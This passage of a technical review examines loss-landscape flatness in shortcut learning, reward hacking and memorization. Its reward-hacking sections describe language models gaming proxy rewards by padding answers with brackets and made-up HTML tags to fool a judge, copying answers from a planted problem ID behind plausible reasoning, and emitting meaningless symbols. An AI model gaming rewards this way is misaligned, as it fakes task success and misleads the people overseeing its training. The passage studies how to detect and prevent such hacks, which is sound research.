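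Wu, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss around the clean and the shortcut networks and found that it was much flatter around the shortcut network. The shortcut network had also moved much less from its starting weights when it first reached 90% training accuracy. They suggest that training settles on the nearest adequate solution, here the shortcut.

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate odd handwritten digits from even ones, after adding a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training set. They estimated the mutual information between the input and the network's internal representation, which measures how much the representation reveals about the image. With the patch, the estimate rose at first and then fell sharply, and the loss on clean images began to rise at about the same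 time. This would make sense if the network had kept little information beyond whether the patch was there. The estimate is an upper bound for infinitely wide networks, so it may not carry over exactly to ordinary ones.

They also plotted the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. Without the patch, the plot had a valley around the final weights, but with the patch it was "surprisingly flat". They left the curvature of these minima to future work.

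Plots like these are weak evidence about volume because they show only one or two directions out of millions. Plots along random directions also mostly reflect the average curvature, which two basins can share even if their volumes differ enormously. For example, one minimum in a network with 1,000 parameters might have curvature 1 in every direction, while another has curvature 91 in 10 directions and 1/11 in the other 990. Both average 1, so plots along random directions would look much alike, but the second basin's volume is larger by about 500 orders of magnitude.

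In both studies, the networks being compared also trained on different data. A pixel or a patch makes the task easier, so the network can become confident sooner, and growing confidence flattens cross-entropy. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness? (2026)*, solutions range widely in sharpness, and SGD converges to the flattest if the uncertainty in the labels is the same in all directions. The data can therefore affect the flatness of the solution, regardless of how good the learned rule is. For the pixel experiment, a fairer test would measure the sharpness of both networks on the modified images, since the network trained on clean images fits nearly all of them.

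### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, come closer to testing cause and effect. They trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is properly nested. The training data left out sequences such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting, as intended, or by checking only that the two kinds of bracket were equal in number.

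Most of their networks learned to count. Across 100 runs, the networks rejected an average of 31% of the badly ordered sequences; a network that fully used the nesting rule would reject all of them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data? (2025)*, which introduced the task, found that networks usually took longer to settle on the nesting rule, often long after they had mastered the training task. Only three of that paper's transformers followed the rule completely.

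Singular learning theory predicts that, between two solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule had the lower LLC by adding training examples that nesting and counting classify in the same way. Some were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them raised the LLC of networks that used nesting and hardly changed the LLC of those that counted. All 100 new networks then learned to count, and on average they rejected 0.4% of the badly ordered sequences.

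Another set of examples had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in a poor order. The researchers expected these examples to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and more for the nesting networks. The relative advantage still moved towards nesting, and the average rejection rate rose to 49.7%.

This is probably the best evidence that the geometry of a shortcut affects whether training finds it, since both changes in behaviour followed the change in relative LLC. But the added examples may also have directly changed which rule the network learned first, with the LLC changing as a side effect. Sequences with two extra brackets at the end teach a network to count accurately, and badly ordered ones teach it to notice errors of order. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and Bayesian learning is still a hypothesis.

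Other recent results on sharpness and changes in the data are inconsistent. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal (2026)* compared networks of the same size by their largest Hessian eigenvalue and their error in deployment. When the networks had to extrapolate biological fitness, sharper ones did better, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between sharpness and error. On an artificial mismatch between training and deployment, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). Neither test isolates a shortcut cue, but both are evidence against choosing the flattest network when conditions will change.

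The opposite intuition, that shortcuts sit in sharper minima, still motivates some methods. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery (2025)* penalizes sharpness to stop an image model from relying too much on specific visual patterns, but it does not report finding that these patterns sit in sharper minima. Some shortcuts surely do, since if orientation were the accidental cue in the DSprites images and colour the intended one, the shortcut would be the sharper solution.

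### Whether SAM helps the harder cue

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, helps networks also learn the harder cue. If simple shortcuts are flat, SAM might have been expected to make networks rely on them more.

They used four image collections, each with two cues that were correlated in training. After training a network with SGD or SAM, they fitted a new linear classifier to its internal features, using data in which the two cues were independent. The classifier's error shows how well the features represent a cue. They called a cue "hard" if the SGD-trained network represented it worse than the other cue.

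| Images | Harder cue | Error after SGD | Error after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (portraits of celebrities) | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR images paired with digits | CIFAR image | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Clothing paired with digits | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM did better in all four, though the Waterbirds and clothing gains are about the size of the variation between runs. It also did as well or better on the easier cue. Springer and colleagues had to fit a new classifier to make use of the harder cue, so the better representation doesn't mean that the original classifier relied on it. The harder cue isn't always the intended one. In Waterbirds it is the background, which most people would call the shortcut if the task were to recognise birds.

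They traced the effect in a small artificial problem, where one cue was a simple linear feature and the other a pair of spirals. They simplified SAM so that its uphill move changed only the last layer's weights, $v_{\text{easy}}$ and $v_{\text{hard}}$. Apart from its sign, an example's gradient for the earlier layers is

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big(v_{\text{easy}}\nabla\Phi_{\text{easy}} + v_{\text{hard}}\nabla\Phi_{\text{hard}}\big)$$

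where $\Phi_{\text{easy}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{hard}}$ are the network's outputs for the two cues and $m$ is the margin. The uphill move mostly weakens the cue that the network has already learned well. Suppose the easy cue contributes 3 to the margin and the hard cue 0.5. The example's weight $\sigma(-m)$ is then 0.029. If the move cuts the easy cue's contribution to 1, the weight rises to 0.182, so an example that the easy cue had already dealt with goes on influencing training. The move also makes $v_{\text{hard}}$ larger relative to $v_{\text{easy}}$, which gives the hard cue a larger share of each step.

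To test whether these two effects cause the improvement, they added each one to ordinary training without SAM's uphill move. Each helped alone, and the two together matched the simplified SAM. So flatness isn't needed to explain the result, at least in the artificial problem. On real images, they confirmed the change in example weights but couldn't isolate the change in step size. Baek and colleagues likewise attribute SAM's benefit on noisy labels to keeping more examples active during training.

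Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found a related effect in a simpler model. They studied linear networks in which each input feature has its own chain of weights, one per layer. With one layer, SAM ends up with the same solution as gradient descent. With two layers, the usual form of SAM can rely on weak features first and move to strong ones later. For a single training example, and after a rescaling of time, the contribution of a feature with strength $\mu_j$ grows at the rate

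$$2\mu_j\left(1-\frac{\rho\mu_j}{n}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the uphill move and $n$ is the size of the gradient, which increases with the weights. Take two features with strengths 1 and 2 and let $\rho = 1$. When $n$ is 2.5, the weak feature grows at a rate of 1.2 and the strong one at 0.8. When $n$ reaches 10, the rates are 1.8 and 3.2, and the strong feature takes over.

This supports the view that SAM changes the course of training through its gradients. The effect is mostly temporary. If the loss goes to zero and the solution settles in one direction, that direction is the same as for gradient descent. If the starting weights are too small, the network shrinks to zero and learns nothing.

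Moon and colleagues define a weak feature by its size in the input, not by how hard it is to compute, so their result doesn't directly explain the spirals. A weak feature also isn't necessarily a better one to use. When they visualised a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, gradient descent emphasised the digit, while SAM put more weight on background pixels. A method that amplifies weak features could therefore strengthen either a faint shortcut or a faint intended cue.

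## Reward hacking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

In the shortcut experiments, the training labels were correct and the loophole lay in the inputs. In reinforcement learning, the scoring can also contain loopholes. A language model writes answers to a prompt, some procedure gives each answer a score called the reward, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means raising this score without doing what the designer wanted.

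Reinforcement learning moves the parameters $\theta$ towards a maximum of the average reward $J(\theta)$ instead of a minimum of the loss. A maximum is sharp if the reward falls quickly as the parameters move away from it. The hope is that reward hacks sit at sharp maxima, so that training avoids them or can easily be made to.

### Stand-ins for the intended reward

Designers can seldom compute the reward they want, so they train on a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of proxy. A reward model is a network that learns from choices between pairs of answers. It is usually trained on the assumption that the chance of preferring answer $a_1$ to answer $a_2$ is $\sigma(R(a_1)-R(a_2))$, so an answer with a reward 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. A rule-based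 reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether a maths answer has the right final number and the correct format. A judge is a second language model that scores the answer.

Most of the experiments below use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

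The usual safeguard against hacking is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting model. If $\pi_1(a)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $a$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model satisfies

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_1(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers is a hack, and that hacks score one point more than all other answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model hacks about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it hacks 99.8% of the time. A hack's initial rarity therefore does little to prevent it when it scores higher, just as a generalizing solution's extra volume does little to prevent a loophole with a lower loss.

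A stronger penalty prevents more hacking but also limits how much the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues therefore looked for a way to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate, without keeping the model close to its starting point.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

Their argument builds on Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who worked with simulated robots and other agents that choose continuous actions. In one task, the shortest way to a goal led through a narrow gap between two obstacles. An agent trained with a standard algorithm took the short way and passed dangerously close to the obstacles. With sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) added, the agent kept a safer distance. (The gap was not a loophole, though. If the designer had wanted the shortest route, the flat solution would have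 been the wrong one.)

Lee and Yoon's explanation is that a small change in the parameters causes a small change in the agent's action. If no small parameter change lowers the reward, then no action change that it could produce lowers the reward either. They state that the agent tolerates action changes up to a size $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta \le \|M\|\,\mathcal{E}$$

to first order. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the radius of the flat region in parameter space and $M$ is the matrix that converts parameter changes into action changes. This is only an upper limit, and a guarantee needs a lower one. Suppose that one part of the action responds to the parameters with strength 10 and another with strength 0.1. A flat region of radius 0.1 then covers changes of 1 in the first part but only 0.01 in the second, so the agent is sure to tolerate arbitrary changes only up to 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues assume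 that the parameters can move the action in every direction, which ensures that some such limit exists.

They then argue in three steps. Penalizing the length of the gradient, known as the gradient norm, favours flat maxima in parameter space. Around a flat maximum, the proxy must vary slowly over nearby answers. They prove this for a policy (the rule that turns prompts into answers) that draws its answers from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread. The slope of the proxy at the average answer is at most

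$$\frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

where $\hat L$ is the largest fall in average reward when all answers shift by up to a distance $D$, $\kappa$ limits how fast the proxy's slope can change, and $Z$ is the random variation in the answers. The final step is that if the true reward is smooth, a proxy that jumps between nearby answers must be wrong. Call two answers nearby if they are at most $\delta$ apart. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L\delta$ between them, and let $P$ be the share of all sampled pairs that are nearby but have proxy rewards more than $K$ apart. Then

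$$\text{excess error} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

The error is the cross-entropy of the proxy's predicted preferences, and the excess is the amount by which it exceeds the true reward's error. For example, if the true reward differs by at most 0.2 between nearby answers and the proxy differs by more than 2 in 10% of pairs, the excess is at least 0.022. Random guessing gives an error of 0.69.

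The inequality shows that a jumpy proxy is wrong, but a smooth proxy can be wrong too. For example, a proxy that gives every answer the same score is perfectly flat but provides no training signal. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not shown whether their method avoids regions that are flat but incorrect.

Most of the assumptions also fail for language models. Their answers are sequences of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no Gaussian policy and no obvious distance between answers. In arithmetic, the true reward isn't smooth under the most natural distance. If the right answer is 18, changing one digit to get 19 drops the true reward from full marks to zero, so an accurate proxy has to jump there too. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps in the model's internal representations. Two differently formatted versions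 of the same wrong answer could then be close together, which is the case they most want to cover. However, they don't prove anything for such a distance.

### Sharpness, gradients and reward errors

The proof is therefore best read as motivation for experiments. One experiment trained Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so Ackermann and colleagues could measure the training reward model's error throughout the run. Every 200 steps, they reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current model. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward across 32 random perturbations of the parameters.

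After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's error fell together. The theory predicts this relationship, but all three quantities followed the same cycle of resets, so they might be related only through the stage of training. More convincingly, when the team strongly penalized the gradient norm in another model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the reward model's error fell below its initial level. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with resets. However, the error can also fall because the sampled answers differ more in quality and are easier to rank.

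Testing 32 directions out of a billion gives limited information about the shape of the maximum. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that every randomly perturbed copy of a language model can score below the original while training is still improving the original. In a large model, a small average curvature is enough to cause this. For example, a model might have a billion parameters, a gradient of length 1 and an average curvature of −0.00001. If each parameter is randomly changed by about 0.001, the gradient moves a copy's reward up or down by about 0.001, but the curvature lowers it by 0.005, so nearly all the copies score worse even though the model isn't at a maximum.

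Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient norm rose as a model began to hack a judge. A rising norm could be a useful warning sign, but it is not specific to hacking. Suppose that on some prompt the model gives a hacked answer with probability $p$, and that this answer gets reward 1 while any other gets 0. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the hack is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. The gradient grows as any new behaviour spreads and shrinks as the behaviour becomes universal. The jumps after each reset in the summarization run came when the model was learning quickly.

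A hack that the model has fully learned can look flat whatever the width of its basin. Fetanat (2026) notes in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* that a group of answers with identical rewards contributes no learning signal in GRPO. If every sampled answer hacks the judge and gets full marks, the reward part of the gradient is therefore zero. Growing confidence similarly made image classifiers look flat. The gradient norm measures the slope at one point, while basin volume depends on how far the high reward extends in every direction. Ackermann and colleagues did not estimate basin volume.

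### Penalizing the gradient

Their main method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the reward. Computing its effect exactly would be expensive, so they use two gradients. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the negative reward at the current parameters $\theta$, and $g_2$ is the gradient at $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$, the update follows

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1)$$

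where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ sets the length of the trial step. In the maths experiments both were 0.001. With those values, apart from limits on gradient size, $g_1$ cancels and only $g_2$ remains. This is nearly the same as SAM, which also moves to a worse point and uses the gradient there, but with a trial step of fixed length.

Two Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the 0.5B model learned to get undeserved high scores by using excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows the share of test problems each model answered correctly.

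| Reward and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Unregularized training against the judge nearly destroyed the 1.5B model's ability to solve the problems, while gradient regularization brought its performance most of the way to that achieved with a rule-based reward. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune either penalty for these experiments, and the 1.5B figures come from single runs.

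Gradient regularization also helped by 3 to 4 points with the rule-based reward, which involves no judge, so some of its benefit doesn't come from avoiding false peaks in a judge's scores. Part of that benefit may come from the formatting checks, which were worth up to 3 reward points, compared with 2 for a correct answer. Without regularization, the 0.5B model optimized for format at the expense of accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues call a kind of hacking. The gains with the judge were much larger, at 20 and 66 points, so the method does seem to counter exploiting the judge.

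The experiment on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, used a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged how often the final answers beat reference answers.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularization | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
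| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

They ran the whole process for the 1.5B model three times, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three runs. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularization in the run with the most accurate reward model, where there was presumably less to exploit.

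Strictly, $g_2$ should come from new answers that the model writes after the trial step, but the team reused the old ones to save time. The old answers also worked better in a test on the summarization task, which fits the theory poorly. The best win rate was 58.4% with old answers and 53.0% with new ones. The team attributes the lower rate to noisier gradients, which is plausible, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, SAM's gains on noisy labels turned out to have little to do with flatness at the end of training, and something similar could be true here.

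The experiments also suggest that geometry alone doesn't keep training out of loopholes. If the judge hack was a sharp maximum, as Ackermann and colleagues argue, ordinary training still found it because it raised the reward. Keeping the model out required an explicit penalty on the gradient. That penalty could also favour a hack if the proxy had a flat maximum at a wrong solution, in which case a low gradient norm would be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but say they haven't seen a case of it.

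### Image generators

The smoothness assumption is more natural for pictures, since a tiny change to an image seldom changes how much people like it. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on a model of human preferences. They measured the sharpness of this reward by how far the score could fall when they slightly changed the pixels of the generated images. During training, scores from two other preference models tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.802 and −0.669. These correlations come from a single training run, so anything else that changed steadily during the run would also correlate with sharpness.

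They also tried to reduce hacking by replacing each image's reward during training with an estimate of the lowest reward among similar images, which they generated by changing the pixels, the generator's parameters, or both. Each change reduced hacking on its own, but using both worked best. Fine-tuning with one existing training method had lowered the score on PickScore, one of the other preference models, from 21.02 to 20.96, and using both changes raised it to 21.12. Another method gained more, from 20.21 to 21.53, on a different set of prompts.

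This is good evidence that some hacks exploit narrow peaks in the reward. Kim and Sim compare these hacks to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. But most of the evidence is about sharpness in image space, which is different from the sharpness of a maximum in parameter space. The same distinction applied to mislabelled photographs.

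### A loophole with correct answers

A reward hack doesn't have to exploit a false peak. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) planted a loophole by giving each maths problem an ID that contained the correct answer. The model could copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it. To test whether the model relied on the ID, they replaced the answer in it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right. By about step 20 of ordinary training, more than 90% of the model's answers relied on the ID.

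In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried flatness methods on the same kind of loophole. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 24,379 problems and measured its true reward on problems without the hint.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
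| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 10) | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and SAM delayed the hack but did not prevent it. For their own method, in the last row, Deng and colleagues first train briefly on examples without the loophole and find the main directions in which the parameters move. They then allow reinforcement learning to move the parameters only in those directions. This worked much better over two passes, but it needs loophole-free examples, which a designer who doesn't know about the loophole may not have.

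The result probably doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory doesn't cover this loophole, which comes from a flaw in the prompt. A copied answer is correct, so the proxy should reward it, and the reward has no false jump between nearby answers. Copying is also a simple rule that works on every training problem, and the experiments on colour and other cues suggest that simple shortcuts can sit in flat regions. Deng and colleagues didn't measure the flatness of the hacked model, so this is not a confirmed case of a flat reward hack, and there seems to be no published measurement of one. The result is still the closest thing to an independent test of gradient regularization, and it is a reason not to treat the method as general protection. A stronger penalty might have delayed the hack further, since Ackermann and colleagues had to tune the penalty's strength when they used reward models.

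Both groups also looked for signs of hacking in the direction of gradients or parameter updates. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the parameter change at step 20 with that at step 80. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacked one, and in some layers of the hacked model it was below 0.1. The lower similarity may just mean that the model changed strategy, which would also happen if it found a better legitimate method.

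Wang and colleagues computed a gradient for each answer, scaled all the gradients to the same length, and sorted them into two groups. After inspecting 16 examples from each group, they identified hacked answers on a programming task with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of around 80%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. Gradient length could not have contributed to this result, because all the gradients had the same length.

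Two other papers study flatness in this setting, but neither tests whether it prevents hacking. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, added SAM to reinforcement learning so that a model would keep a variety of correct solutions instead of repeating the most likely one. The model then solved more maths problems when given 256 attempts at each. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) reports that limiting sharp gradient steps made training more stable and improved performance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, concludes that hacking is a structural consequence of optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not a product of particular training choices. If so, changing the optimizer should delay hacking more often than it prevents it.

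### Training by random perturbation

Evolution strategies build a preference for flat regions into the search itself. At each step, the algorithm makes copies of the model with random changes to the parameters, scores them, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. This optimizes the average reward over a neighbourhood:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+s\,\xi)\big] \approx J(\theta) - \tfrac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

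where $s$ is the size of the random changes, $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $H$ is the Hessian of the negative reward. A maximum with high average curvature therefore counts for less.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to Qwen2.5 7B, using only 30 copies of the model per step. They rewarded answers for being about as long as the shortest correct one, but not for being correct. With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any KL penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking. They suggest that parameter settings close to a hacked solution usually don't earn high rewards, but say there is still no direct evidence for their account of the reward landscape.

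They also give an explanation that doesn't involve flatness. GRPO samples each token from the model's probabilities, so it has many chances to produce a strange symbol that earns a high reward. In their version of evolution strategies, each copy of the model always picks its most likely token, so a symbol that is unlikely in every copy never appears and training can't reinforce it. The two methods may therefore differ in which hacks they find rather than in which hacks they can converge on.

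Even if hacks are sharper, averaging over a neighbourhood does not always prevent them. Suppose a hack scores 1.0 and an honest solution scores 0.9. The algorithm favours the honest solution only if the random changes lower the hack's score by at least 0.1 more on average than they lower the honest solution's. It can still select a hack that scores much higher than the honest solution, or one that is no more fragile.

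In an online discussion of the method, *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies*, one commenter doubted that hacks are more fragile in general. The commenter argued that what counts as "reward hacking" depends on what people wanted, so there is little reason to expect all hacks to respond to parameter changes in the same way. The brackets that fooled a judge and the answers copied from a problem ID support this, since the same kind of regularization worked against one and only delayed the other.

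Someone in the same discussion proposed plotting the reward around hacked solutions against the size of the random changes. A fair test would compare a model that hacks with one that doesn't, on the same prompts and with similar proxy rewards. It would also have to measure both models before the hack became so probable that its gradient vanished.

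## Recited text and narrow fine-tuning in language models

A reward hack that works on most prompts is a general habit, while a memorized passage helps a model predict only that passage. Language models still memorize a lot of text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from the start of its first chapter heading, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company Goodfire. The company's researchers found that memorized text is stored in flat directions of the loss landscape, although one would expect it in the sharpest directions if memorization is sharp.

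### Ordering weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues studied the 7-billion and 1-billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected passages that each model had memorized. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduced the following 48 tokens exactly.

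They analysed one weight matrix $W$ at a time. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the matrix and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and estimated the curvature with an approximation called K-FAC:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$$

Here $F_W$ is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian. Each pair of an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ and an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ gives one direction in weight space, $u_i v_j^{\top}$, with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the product of their eigenvalues. The eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is large if the input pattern $v_j$ is common and strong, and $\lambda_i$ is large if the loss is very sensitive to the output pattern $u_i$. A direction therefore has high curvature if the model uses it on a lot of text and the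 predictions depend on it.

The matrix is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The edit kept the directions with the highest curvature, just enough of them to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set all the other coefficients to zero. In the 7B model, it changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

Memorized and ordinary text differ only in how strongly they activate each direction. At layer 22, memorized text activated the lower half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Removing the low-curvature directions nevertheless stopped most of the recitation. The table shows the share of passages that each model still recited exactly. For the historical quotations, the model had to supply the last eight tokens. Perplexity is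 the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
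| 1B, low curvature removed | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, small singular values removed | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. It transferred poorly to the quotations, which weren't on its list.

The comparison with singular values fits a curvature explanation less well. Removing the weakest singular components of a matrix, which requires neither the loss nor any data, worked about as well as the curvature edit in the 7B model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular directions happen to line up with the curvature directions, but they didn't test this directly. In the 1B model, the curvature edit had a clear advantage on quotations.

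Removing low-curvature directions also worked better than the singular-value edit in an image model trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. It cut the share of random labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit removed just as many random labels, but it recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images.

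The edit doesn't fully erase the text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, a standard stress test, the 7B model's average verbatim recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### What else the flat directions hold

The edit also damaged some abilities that people want to keep. These are the 7B model's scores before and after:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
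| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions, with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The edited model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. In one maths problem about sheep, it reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

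Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its sums or whether exact calculation needs delicate mechanisms that little other text uses. In either case, low average curvature seems to indicate that a direction is rarely used, not that its use is undesirable. A loophole that works on nearly every training prompt, such as copying the answer from a problem's ID, would presumably rely on high-curvature directions, as general reasoning does, so removing low-curvature directions would leave the loophole in place.

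### Sharp for one example, flat on average

These results seem to contradict the evidence that memorized examples are sharp. For instance, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports high loss curvature around mislabelled and atypical training images. The paper measures curvature with respect to the pixels, but curvature with respect to the weights is probably high too, because slightly changing the weights that store a passage should spoil the recitation.

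The contradiction disappears when we distinguish the curvature for one example from the average over all examples. Suppose a model is trained on a million examples. One direction in weight space stores a single memorized example, with curvature 1,000 for that example and 0 for the rest. Another direction is used for every example, with curvature 1 for each.

| | Memorizing direction | Shared direction |
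|---|---|---|
| Curvature for the memorized example | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average curvature | 0.001 | 1 |
| Rise in that example's loss after a step of 0.1 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Rise in the average loss after the same step | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

The memorizing direction is a thousand times sharper for its own example and a thousand times flatter on average. Averaging dilutes such individual directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average", but strictly they can't cancel, because no example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is negative.

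This dilution affects common sharpness tests differently. The largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian is 1 in this example, and it would still be 1 if the model had memorized 100,000 examples in 100,000 separate directions. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, so it would rise by only 0.001 for one memorized example but by 100 for 100,000 of them. A network trained on random labels can therefore look sharp when measured by its trace, because it has memorized every example, while a language model that recites a few books may not.

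Basin volume measured with an ordinary loss cutoff does not detect rare memorization. If forgetting the example completely raises its loss by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001, far below the cutoff of 0.1 that several groups used. A network that recites the example and one that has forgotten it therefore count as points in the same basin. The local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia has the same limitation, because it averages the change in predictions over the data. A loophole that matters in only a handful of training episodes would be just as hard to detect, and a general preference for flat or wide regions would do almost nothing to stop a network from learning it.

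An average over examples can still reveal memorization when it is widespread. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in image generators, the average curvature over training images rose as the model began to copy them. This average couldn't show how often the model would copy a particular image.

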